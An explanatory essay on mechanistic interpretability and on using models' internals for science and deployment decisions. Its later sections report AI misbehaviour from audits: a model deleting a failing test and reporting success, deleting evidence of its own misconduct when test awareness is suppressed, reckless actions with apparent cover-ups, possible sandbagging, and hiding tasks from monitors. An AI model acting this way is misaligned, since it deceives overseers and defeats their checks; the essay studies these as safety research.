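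Both teams had evidence from the weights and from interventions. Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues found further structure that connected the two accounts and turned their own explanation into a compact proof. For networks trained on shuffles of five items, the proof ran about three times as fast as testing all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't obtain any meaningful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

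The earlier teams had therefore found real patterns but hadn't explained enough to account for the networks' accuracy. Someone might still find a cleverer proof based on one of the earlier accounts, so this result doesn't quite refute them. Wu and colleagues' explanation is incomplete by the same standard, since more than half of the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee. Their threefold speedup is also modest for a network that anyone can test exhaustively in moments.

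### Replacing proof with presumption

Gross and colleagues found that noise is a major obstacle to compact proofs. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects on the right answer's score, each no larger than 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them lowering the score, by a total of 1. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.1 or less. If the right answer leads by 0.5 before these effects are counted, the network will almost always be correct, but the proof will fail. In a large network, such errors accumulate over many layers.

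The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, hopes to get round this with heuristic explanations. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed formalising a presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. In the example, the estimate of the total error would start at about 0.1, and would rise if someone showed that 50 of the effects came from the same feature and always pointed the same way. Like a proof, such an argument is based on the network's structure, but new considerations can overturn it.

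The center has also suggested a way to score these explanations, called surprise accounting. The total surprise is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we accept it. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If we expected it to guess, this would be 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that takes 50 bits to state and leads us to expect 95% accuracy leaves 1,000 × log₂(1/0.95), or about 74 bits, so the total falls to about 124. As with Dennett's patterns, an explanation is good if it removes more bits of surprise than it takes to state.

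These explanations don't have to make sense to people. The center hopes an algorithm could produce one for a whole network, and the explanation might be as large as the network itself. It could be complete even if it is too large for a person to hold in mind. But people would have to rely on what it implies, such as an estimate of how often the network will do something dangerous, without following the explanation themselves.

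Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested one part of this idea in 2024 by estimating the probability that small transformers would produce very rare outputs. Extrapolating from the distribution of activations, which is closer to understanding the network, worked better than sampling inputs at random. But a more sophisticated form of testing, which searched for inputs likely to produce the output and then corrected for the bias this introduced, worked better than both on these small models.

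### How hard it is to find the right circuit

A complete explanation might exist without anyone being able to find it. The 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 have 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, which is far too many to test. Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2024 that many versions of the circuit search problem are intractable, including finding the smallest circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour. This means that no method can solve every case quickly, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Many versions remain intractable even if we accept an approximate answer.

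These results concern the hardest networks, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also found that some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding a sufficient circuit with at least one part it needs, even if other parts are unnecessary. But researchers shouldn't expect a general method for confirming that no smaller circuit exists or that they have found every circuit.

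### Ideal texts and useful omissions

In 1981, the philosopher Peter Railton described an ideal explanatory text, which would include everything relevant to why an event happened. Nobody could write this text for most events, but Railton thought that an actual explanation succeeds by giving some of the information in it. A partial account of a network can therefore be a good explanation. A more complete account would still explain more, which fits Gao's ambition.

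The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that leaving things out can make an explanation better. Explanations help people see causal patterns, and the details of a case can hide those patterns. Scientists even include assumptions they know are false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which makes it easier to see how pressure depends on temperature. Which pattern matters depends on what someone wants to understand, so a longer explanation of the same event isn't always better.

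Freezing the rest of a network at its average activation is an idealisation of this kind. It is reasonable when the bank's engineer wants to explain why the network refused an applicant with large debts, if the rest of the network made little difference to that decision. But if the bank wants to promise that race will never affect any decision, the engineer would have to establish a limit on the effect of the omitted parts, because race could affect a decision through one of them. So far, compact proofs have provided such limits only for very small networks.

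## Using an explanation of a model to learn about the world

A scientist who studies a network to learn about disease or planets hopes it has picked up something people have missed. To learn it from the network, the scientist needs evidence for two separate claims: that the network uses some property, and that this property matters in the world. A guarantee that covers every input is rarely necessary.

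Suppose patching has shown that the bank's network refuses people because they have many credit cards. An economist at the bank wants to know whether having many cards makes people default, or whether people who are already short of money open more cards. No experiment on the network can settle this, because the network would have learned the same pattern either way. The economist would have to study borrowers, for example by offering an extra card to randomly chosen customers and counting how many default.

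Either claim can be true without the other. The pneumonia models did use asthma to predict a lower risk of death, but asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. Conversely, a mistaken explanation of the bank's network could lead the economist to a true belief about borrowers.

### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that when we fail to understand the world through neural networks, the main reason is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

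She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses a checkerboard and two kinds of coin. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. This shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, whether the model is run with coins or on a computer. To explain why a real city is segregated, researchers also needed evidence that such preferences affect where people move, and they found limited evidence of this only years later.

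Sullivan compares networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Its link uncertainty is low because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good guide to cancer. Another guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time (83% for women). The researchers who built it took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and facial features. But the network also picked up on grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Its link uncertainty is therefore very high.

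Critics agree that missing evidence limits understanding, but they deny that opacity is harmless. The networks being compared are equally opaque, so comparing them can't show how opacity affects understanding.

Critics also reject an analogy that the argument relies on. Sullivan points out that a climate scientist can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing which of two methods it uses. The critics reply that the scientist knows what a factorial is, but nobody can state the function that a network for reading handwritten digits has learned, except by listing examples, and there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Schelling also chose the rule for his coins, whereas a network's rules come from training.

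Sullivan still thinks we need to know, at a high level, what the network relies on, and that saliency maps can often show this. That is optimistic, since a saliency map covers one input at a time and some methods give similar maps for trained networks and networks with random weights. If saliency maps aren't good enough, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Researchers can't look for evidence that a property causes a disease until they know which property the network used, so they have to reduce the opacity before they can reduce the link uncertainty.

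Sullivan's later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats scientific networks as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their targets. Schelling's board is such a model. However, unlike with Schelling's board, we usually don't know what a network has left out.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. It combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, although the network was not trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for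 concepts that people don't already have.

They represented each concept as a direction v in the activations. To find one, they took a position and compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with a worse one from its search. They then looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which

v · zₜ⁺ > v · zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse continuation. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) They used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training.

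Many directions satisfy such inequalities by chance or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in them. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

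Next, the researchers checked whether v could be reconstructed better from directions found in AlphaZero's games than from the same number found in grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%, which left fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates. The check is an imperfect test of novelty, since a concept that grandmasters know could pass because it is rare in their games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They attempted one set, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

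| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. With 8 gains and 2 losses of at least one puzzle each, the differences between concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which would put the average less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

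The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on random puzzles from AlphaZero's games, as some of the AI students had. If such a group had improved just as much, the concepts would have contributed nothing. The grandmasters may have improved only because they learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with players this strong, who look for such moves anyway. Orgad and colleagues count the study among their examples of well-validated research. That description fits the experiments with AI students but overstates the evidence from the grandmasters.

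In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. Without Black's pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. But the researchers say it isn't clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so nobody can yet state the concept in words.

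In chess, the link between the model and the world is unusually strong. AlphaZero's results are good evidence that its plans win games, and players can check a plan with another chess program. The evidence that AlphaZero uses the direction v is weaker. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, so they could have learned from the puzzles even if AlphaZero did not use v. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the activations along v and see whether AlphaZero stops following the plan.

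### Orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the force law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999.

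They then trained the network a little further on a different task, which was to give the force between a planet and its sun:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that already worked with Newton's quantities should have needed few examples. When the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

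The researchers repeated the experiment with 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data. For five samples of the network's predictions, the program returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. As a control, they applied the same program to a simple predictor that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, and the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

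The task was harder for the network than this control makes it look, because the network received only positions. A planet's acceleration is GM/r², where M is the mass of its sun, so a light planet's own mass barely affects its path. No network could calculate the force without knowing that mass. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. Since the masses don't change along an orbit, the network only had to learn how force varies with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move noticeably, but the resulting law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

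The experiment is good evidence that the network doesn't extend its knowledge to new tasks as a network using Newton's law would. It is weaker evidence about what the network does instead. A program that has to return a short formula will return one even for messy predictions, so the five formulas may not be laws that the network follows. The researchers also studied outputs after further training, not the original network's activations. Those activations could represent something like force even if the further training didn't make use of it.

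In a similar experiment, Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it to reconstruct the board. The network often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves. Someone who studies such a network to discover the rules of the world might find only the distinctions that helped it with its training task.

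This kind of test also requires researchers to specify the theory they are looking for. They could check for Newton's law because physicists already know it, but they couldn't have used the test to discover it. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues did recover the law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network.

If a physicist had proposed one of the five formulas as a law of nature, astronomical observations would have refuted it. Even without those observations, the formulas differed between samples, which suggested that they came from the analysis rather than from the planets.

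### Hypotheses about disease and drugs

Medical networks are often used where nobody knows the right answer. The deep patient model, which Sullivan discusses, learned from the hospital records of about 700,000 people. Its developers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. The model improved accuracy by 15%, but one developer said of such models that "we don't know how they work".

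The model did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is only weak evidence of illness. This suggests that for other diseases the model relies partly on which tests doctors ordered. If so, a pattern that seems to be an early sign of disease may only show that a doctor was already worried.

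Researchers could check this by testing the model at a hospital where doctors order tests for different reasons, or on patients who all had the same tests. If a pattern disappeared, it reflected doctors' habits. If it persisted, it would be worth investigating by following patients over time or running a trial, as Sullivan recommends. Until then, the model shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but not why anyone develops it.

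In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Felix Wong and colleagues drew a hypothesis from a network and tested it in the laboratory. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing, and whether they harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million other compounds. Then they searched each promising molecule for a smaller part that would score highly by itself. Such a part is a hypothesis about what makes the molecule work, stated in terms chemists already use.

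They tested 283 compounds, and the active ones were concentrated in the groups the search had picked out. One group worked against strains resistant to the antibiotic methicillin and reduced infections in mice. If compounds from these groups had been active no more often than other compounds with equally high scores, the networks would still have been useful, but the explanations would have added nothing.

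The results in mice are evidence about the drug, but they don't show why the networks scored it highly. The part of a molecule that the search picked out could kill bacteria even if a network scored the molecule highly for some other reason. Chemists can test that part's effect directly by making nearly identical molecules with and without it.

### When a wrong explanation can still be useful

An unfaithful explanation can therefore be a good source of hypotheses, provided that someone can test them without relying on the network. What matters is how often they turn out to be true, compared with hypotheses from a cheaper source. (This is a looser sense of fruitfulness than the one in *Evaluating Explanations*.)

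Suppose explanations of a network suggest 100 possible causes of a disease, and only 5 are real. A laboratory test detects 80% of real causes and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, so we would expect it to confirm 4 real causes and about 5 false ones. A second, independent test with the same error rates would leave about 3.2 real causes and 0.24 false ones, so 93% of the remaining causes would be real. The explanations would therefore be useful even though 95% of the causes they suggested were false. But if a simple table of correlations in the medical records also suggested 5 real causes in 100, explaining the network would have been unnecessary.

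Researchers can rely less on testing when each test is slow or expensive. A clinical trial can take years, so they can't run one for each of 100 guesses. Testing is also less reliable if they use the same records that trained the network, because an accidental pattern in those records would appear again in the test and seem real.

Faithfulness still has some value in science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network without an explanation to an oracle, which we can believe only because of its track record or how it was made. An unfaithful explanation leaves us in much the same position. We have little reason to expect that if the first hypothesis we draw from it succeeds, the next one will too. If the hypothesis fails, we can't tell whether the network learned something false or we misread the network.

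A decision to release a model is different because it often depends on a claim about the model itself. Suppose a company releases a model because an explanation of its activations indicates that it isn't deceptive. The company can't test that explanation with an experiment on bacteria, and may discover that the explanation was unfaithful only when the model deceives someone. A laboratory can benefit from a method that is wrong 95 times in 100 because the laboratory discards the failures. But a company that relied on 100 safety claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, should expect about five to be false, and one might be enough to cause serious harm.

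*Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), also by Sullivan, argues that the worse the consequences of a model being wrong, the more outside evidence we need that it is right about the world, and the more transparency about how it reaches its conclusions.

A dermatologist could use a doubtful explanation of the melanoma network to look for a new warning sign, because a biopsy would show whether each suspicious mole was cancerous. If a hospital instead used the network to decide who gets a biopsy, nobody would check the moles it classified as harmless.

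## Using an explanation to decide whether to deploy a model

Before releasing a model, a company may search the model's activations for signs of a hidden fault, such as a tendency to deceive users. If the search finds nothing, the company's confidence that the fault is absent should depend on how likely the search was to find it in a model that had it.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model has the fault. The search catches 30% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have the fault and the search would miss 70 of them. It would also find nothing in the 900 sound models. So 70 of the 970 models that pass have the fault, or about 7%. If the search caught 90% of faults, 10 of the 910 models that pass would have the fault, or about 1%. In general,

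P(fault | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the probability before the search, d is the share of faults the search catches, and f is the share of sound models in which it raises a false alarm. If d and f are equal, the answer is p, and the search has told the company nothing.

Whether 7% is low enough depends on how the harm of releasing a faulty model compares with the benefit of releasing a sound one. If the harm would be 19 times the benefit, the company should release the model only when the probability of a fault is below 5%. Finding nothing with the weaker search can't change that decision, because 10% and 7% are both too high. But the search may still be worth running because it might find a fault. If it raises a false alarm in 5% of sound models, an alarm would increase the probability of a fault from 10% to 40%, while finding nothing would reduce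 it only to 7.6%.

Running several weak searches helps if they miss different faults. Three independent searches that each catch 30% of faults would together miss 0.7³, or 34%. If all three found nothing, the 10% chance of a fault would fall to 3.7%. Three searches that use the same sparse autoencoder would probably miss many of the same faults.

Companies rarely know d. Auditing games give a rough estimate, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions four exercises in which the company tried its auditing methods on models it had trained to misbehave. Four exercises are too few to measure d well. Even if auditors caught the fault in all four, their true success rate could be as low as 47%, because at that rate they would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈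 0.05).

Barez and colleagues want anyone who reports a negative finding to state its coverage, meaning the share of behaviours, features or computations they examined. In their example, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no deception circuit, but one could be in the other 70%. Coverage isn't the same as d, because researchers who happened to examine the right 30% might catch nearly every fault. In another of their examples, a safety team checks the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless-sounding description.

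Barez and colleagues also recommend careful wording. Researchers should write that they found no deception circuit among, say, the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that none exists. If they searched a stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, their finding applies to the stand-in, which may compute things differently from the model.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

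When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its published safety evaluations included techniques from mechanistic interpretability for the first time, according to *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. The model had behaved very well in tests, but it often wrote that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

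Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report on its tests of the model, describes an experiment on this question:

1. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and looked for features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour during the later stages of training. They chose four, for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and AI safety.
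2. They added six related features and four directions made from pairs of prompts. One direction was the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario".
3. They gave the model 100 scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. They suppressed each of the 14 directions in turn, by steering against it at every token.
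4. As a control, they did the same with ten random features from the autoencoder.

| Model | Scenarios with misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random features suppressed | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, awareness directions suppressed | mostly 0% to 5%, at most 8% to 9% |
| Sonnet 4 (an earlier model), unchanged | about 11% |

The unchanged Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios. Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced this significantly.

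In one scenario, the model learns that a compliance scan may soon discover that it has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques. Normally it refused to delete the evidence. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The normal response hadn't mentioned a test, so unstated awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it in writing, which is unusual, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may simply have impaired its reasoning.

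The random features are a useful control because they show that an arbitrary disturbance doesn't cause misbehaviour. However, they had the same size as the other autoencoder features but may have differed in size from the four directions made from prompts. Some of the 14 directions might combine awareness of a test with a tendency to behave well, so that suppressing them removes both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. The 9% is evidence that the 0% depended partly on the model recognising the tests. It doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because the researchers chose steering strengths that gave large effects without making the output incoherent.

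The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to see whether the four original features mattered without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. They could account for only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

Results on other tests were more reassuring. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unchanged model mentioned a test every time and never misbehaved. Suppressing its awareness of being tested led to misaligned actions in at most a few of the 50, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. This is good evidence of a real improvement, because most of the gap with Sonnet 4 remained. In scenarios about financial crimes, the rate of misbehavior stayed at zero, but the unchanged model had mentioned a test only 10% of the time, so there may have been less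 awareness to suppress. On the original 100 scenarios, the case for an improvement is weak if we use the worst result, because a difference between 9% and 11% could easily be chance.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model's awareness of being tested probably wasn't the main reason for its better results, though it still had some effect. The model had also improved in situations that could easily have occurred in ordinary use, where it had no way to know it was being tested.

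The audit gave Anthropic a reason to trust its scenario tests less and to call for more realistic ones, but it doesn't seem to have determined the conditions of release. Anthropic chose ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 because the model did as well as or better than earlier models with those safeguards on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of virology.

Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because it didn't trust them to represent real behaviour. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, the company explained that the model's output often mentioned being tested, and that the company expected the model's awareness of testing to be high even when the output didn't mention it. A company can reasonably discard a favourable test result for this reason, but it then has less evidence that the model is safe.

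### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the limited release to the model's ability to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic based this decision on tests of what the model could do, not on evidence from its activations.

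The researchers nevertheless examined the activations in much more detail than before. They looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested, using a tool that describes activations in words, much like a natural language autoencoder. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed such awareness, mostly without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, they checked about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside Anthropic and found awareness in seven, or 0.3%. The difference suggests that the tool detects something real, though a separate probe for awareness agreed with it only weakly.

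They also repeated the suppression experiment on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. This time the random directions came from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing awareness increased misbehaviour moderately, mainly by making the model more willing to help with harmful requests. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the model still misbehaved less than two of its predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

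One case from training shows why finding nothing with a single tool is weak evidence. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but the tool that describes activations produced descriptions that referred to grading at about 10% of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for grading. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn one. An auditor who had only the autoencoder would have found no sign that the model was thinking about a grader.

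The descriptions aren't conclusive either. The prompt stated that most of the model's reward would come from making the tests pass, so the descriptions might partly have repeated the prompt. Anthropic also didn't test whether these representations affected what the model did.

Internal evidence can also help people decide which transcripts to read. *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card by the GitHub user hugobowne, describes how Anthropic monitored features for deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and similar concepts during training. A program flagged transcripts in which these features were unusually active and grouped them for review. A false alarm does little harm here, because a reviewer can read the transcript and dismiss it.

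According to the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic dealt with evaluation awareness mainly by relying on monitored use of the model by its own staff, since this was real work and not a test. But ordinary work may not include the strange or extreme situations in which a model would misbehave, so Anthropic used the suppression experiments as supporting evidence for those situations. It acknowledges having no direct evidence that suppression would reliably reveal hidden misalignment, and it didn't use suppression in its most realistic audits.

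Nobody knows d for this method. Anthropic has a better idea of d for one component of its training monitor. That component reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, but the figure applies only to kinds of cheating someone had already thought of.

Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of the model's first version before giving staff wide access to it, and the model passed. The most worrying behaviour emerged during staff use. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, appeared to cover them up. Anthropic later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. It added training against these behaviours and judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

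System cards from later in 2026 contain more evidence from models' internals. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that when the model takes reckless actions, its activations indicate that it is aware the actions are transgressive. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from very low to low because of behavioural evidence, namely incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

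### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has to specify which claim each piece of evidence supports, so a reader can see how the argument would be affected if a finding about the model's internals turned out to be wrong.

The *Alignment Risk Update* has much the same form. It covers harm that a model causes on its own initiative, and it leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. For a model to cause such harm, it must attempt something harmful and succeed, so

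P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Anthropic considers six routes to harm, such as sabotaging safety research or inserting security flaws that a future model could use, and lists the factors that reduce the risk of each. For the security flaws, the factors are that the model probably has no inclination to insert them, that its work is monitored, and that ordinary computer security is in place. Anthropic rates each of these as moderate, and it doesn't rate any factor higher than that for any of the six routes.

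The argument rests mainly on staff use, training data and tests of the model's abilities, so it would lose little if the suppression experiments turned out to be worthless. But two parts of the argument share an assumption. Anthropic thinks the model is too bad at keeping secrets to hide consistent bad intentions from an audit, and that this weakness would also help its monitors notice harmful actions. If each part had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, both would fail 1% of the time. If instead there was a 10% chance that Anthropic had misjudged how well the model keeps secrets, and that mistake made both parts fail, both would fail 10% of the time.

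Tests give some support to the assumption. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. When it reasoned at length, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, which is still low but up from about zero for earlier models. However, Anthropic can't rule out that the model deliberately did badly, since it can probably recognise such tests. Better evidence from inside the model could support the assumption without relying on the model to try its best.

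Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the premise that nobody will fully understand these systems, and proposes six conditions for relying on a partial understanding. The people who rely on it should:

- limit its scope and state its assumptions;
- provide evidence that others can inspect;
- make someone responsible;
- keep the remaining unknowns visible;
- make sure that someone can act on it;
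- update it as the system changes.

The *Alignment Risk Update* does fairly well on scope and unknowns. It does less well on inspection, because outsiders can't rerun the experiments without the model's private weights, and Anthropic redacted parts of the public report. Updating is also a problem for the internal evidence, because the suppression experiments used an early version of Mythos Preview and Anthropic kept changing the model's training afterward. A direction that represented awareness in the early version might represent it less well in the final one.

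### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the bank's network. Mahale quotes several of the Act's requirements from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments. The table compares the Act's main requirements for explanation with what the bank could provide.

| Provision | What it asks for | What the bank could provide |
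|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | The general logic of the system and its algorithms | A description of the design, training and inputs; a circuit only if other analysts would find it too |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | An assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs | The tools it uses, with their error rates and controls |
| Article 13 | Enough transparency for users of the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately | Instructions, accuracy for different groups, and known failures |
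| Article 14(4)(c) | Overseers who can interpret the output correctly | Training for loan officers, and tests of whether explanations improve their judgement |
| Article 86(1) | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, for people affected by certain decisions | An account of what the network and the loan officer each contributed, with the inputs that made the difference |

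These provisions don't specify a method, and the bank could meet most of them without a circuit. For Article 86, a counterfactual explanation might be enough. A filed circuit would be hard to defend because Mahale's analyses disagreed so often. Even the simplest statement Mahale derived for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs of analyses. The transparent models Rudin recommends would make all five demands easier to meet, because the bank could file the model itself.

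American lenders have a similar duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Suppose one attribution method ranks debt as the main reason for a refusal and another ranks the number of credit cards first. The bank should test both explanations rather than choose the one that sounds better in a letter. It could lower the debt in the model's input while keeping the number of cards the same, then lower the number of cards while keeping the debt the same, and see which change leads to approval. If approval requires both changes, the letter should mention both reasons.

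Meeting these duties wouldn't show that the network is safe to deploy. The bank could give every rejected applicant an accurate explanation and still not notice that the network used postcodes as a substitute for race, since each explanation covers only one decision. An audit like the one of Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't help an applicant either, because applicants want to know why the bank refused them, not whether the network recognises tests. So before a regulator can judge what a company has filed, it has to decide whether it wants an explanation that helps someone contest a decision or evidence about how a system will behave in general.

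### The case for imperfect internal evidence

Internal evidence is most useful for faults that behavioural tests are likely to miss. Suppose again that the probability of a fault is 10%, and that neither kind of search raises false alarms. If behavioural tests catch 80% of faults, passing them lowers the probability to 2.2%. If an independent internal search that catches 30% of faults also finds nothing, the probability falls only a little further, to 1.5%. But if the model recognises every test and hides the fault, passing the behavioural tests leaves the probability at 10%. The internal search would still have a 30% chance of catching the fault, and finding nothing would lower the probability to 7%.

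In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, for example, the behavioural tests found no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, and more scenarios of the same kind would probably have given a similar result. Suppressing the internal signals gave Anthropic a reason to doubt the original result. It didn't need to understand the model fully or know exactly what each of the 14 directions represented.

Barez and colleagues recommend using mechanistic interpretability as one of several layers of defence, so that it and behavioural safeguards can each catch what the other misses. They don't think developers should generally have to wait for a complete explanation before releasing a model, because waiting would delay its benefits and the lessons from real use. They make an exception for high-stakes uses.

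### False confidence

Weak evidence does no harm if people give it the right weight, but they may give it too much. For example, a company might estimate a 10% chance that a model has a fault, and release the model only if that chance falls below 5%. It searches for faults and finds none. If it believes the search catches 90% of faults, it will lower its estimate to about 1% and release the model. But if the search really catches only 30%, the chance of a fault is about 7%, and the company should have held the model back. Without the search, it would have kept its estimate of 10% and made the right decision.

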